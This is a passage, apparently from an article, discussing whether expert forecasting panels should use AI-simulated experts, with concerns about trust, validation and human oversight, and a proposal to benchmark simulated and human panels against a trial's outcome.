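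Some workshop participants also doubted whether there was enough evidence to support using simulated experts, and policymakers may trust them less than human experts even when the two are equally accurate. Others were keen to test them because few people understand both AI and the relevant field. Jackson and colleagues don't rule them out, but recommend more validation and human oversight. A model with its filters on may also refuse to answer questions about biological weapons, and a panel may not be allowed to send confidential questions to a company's servers.

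For now, a panel could use simulated experts to test its wording and to suggest which estimates a piece of news might change, while leaving their own estimates out of the average. Active Site's second trial offers a fairer test of simulated experts than any comparison with human opinion. Before the results come out, the organisers could collect forecasts from the 12 members and from simulated panels built on several companies' models, and publish all of them. This would let readers compare both kinds of panel with a true value, though one trial couldn't show which kind is better in general.
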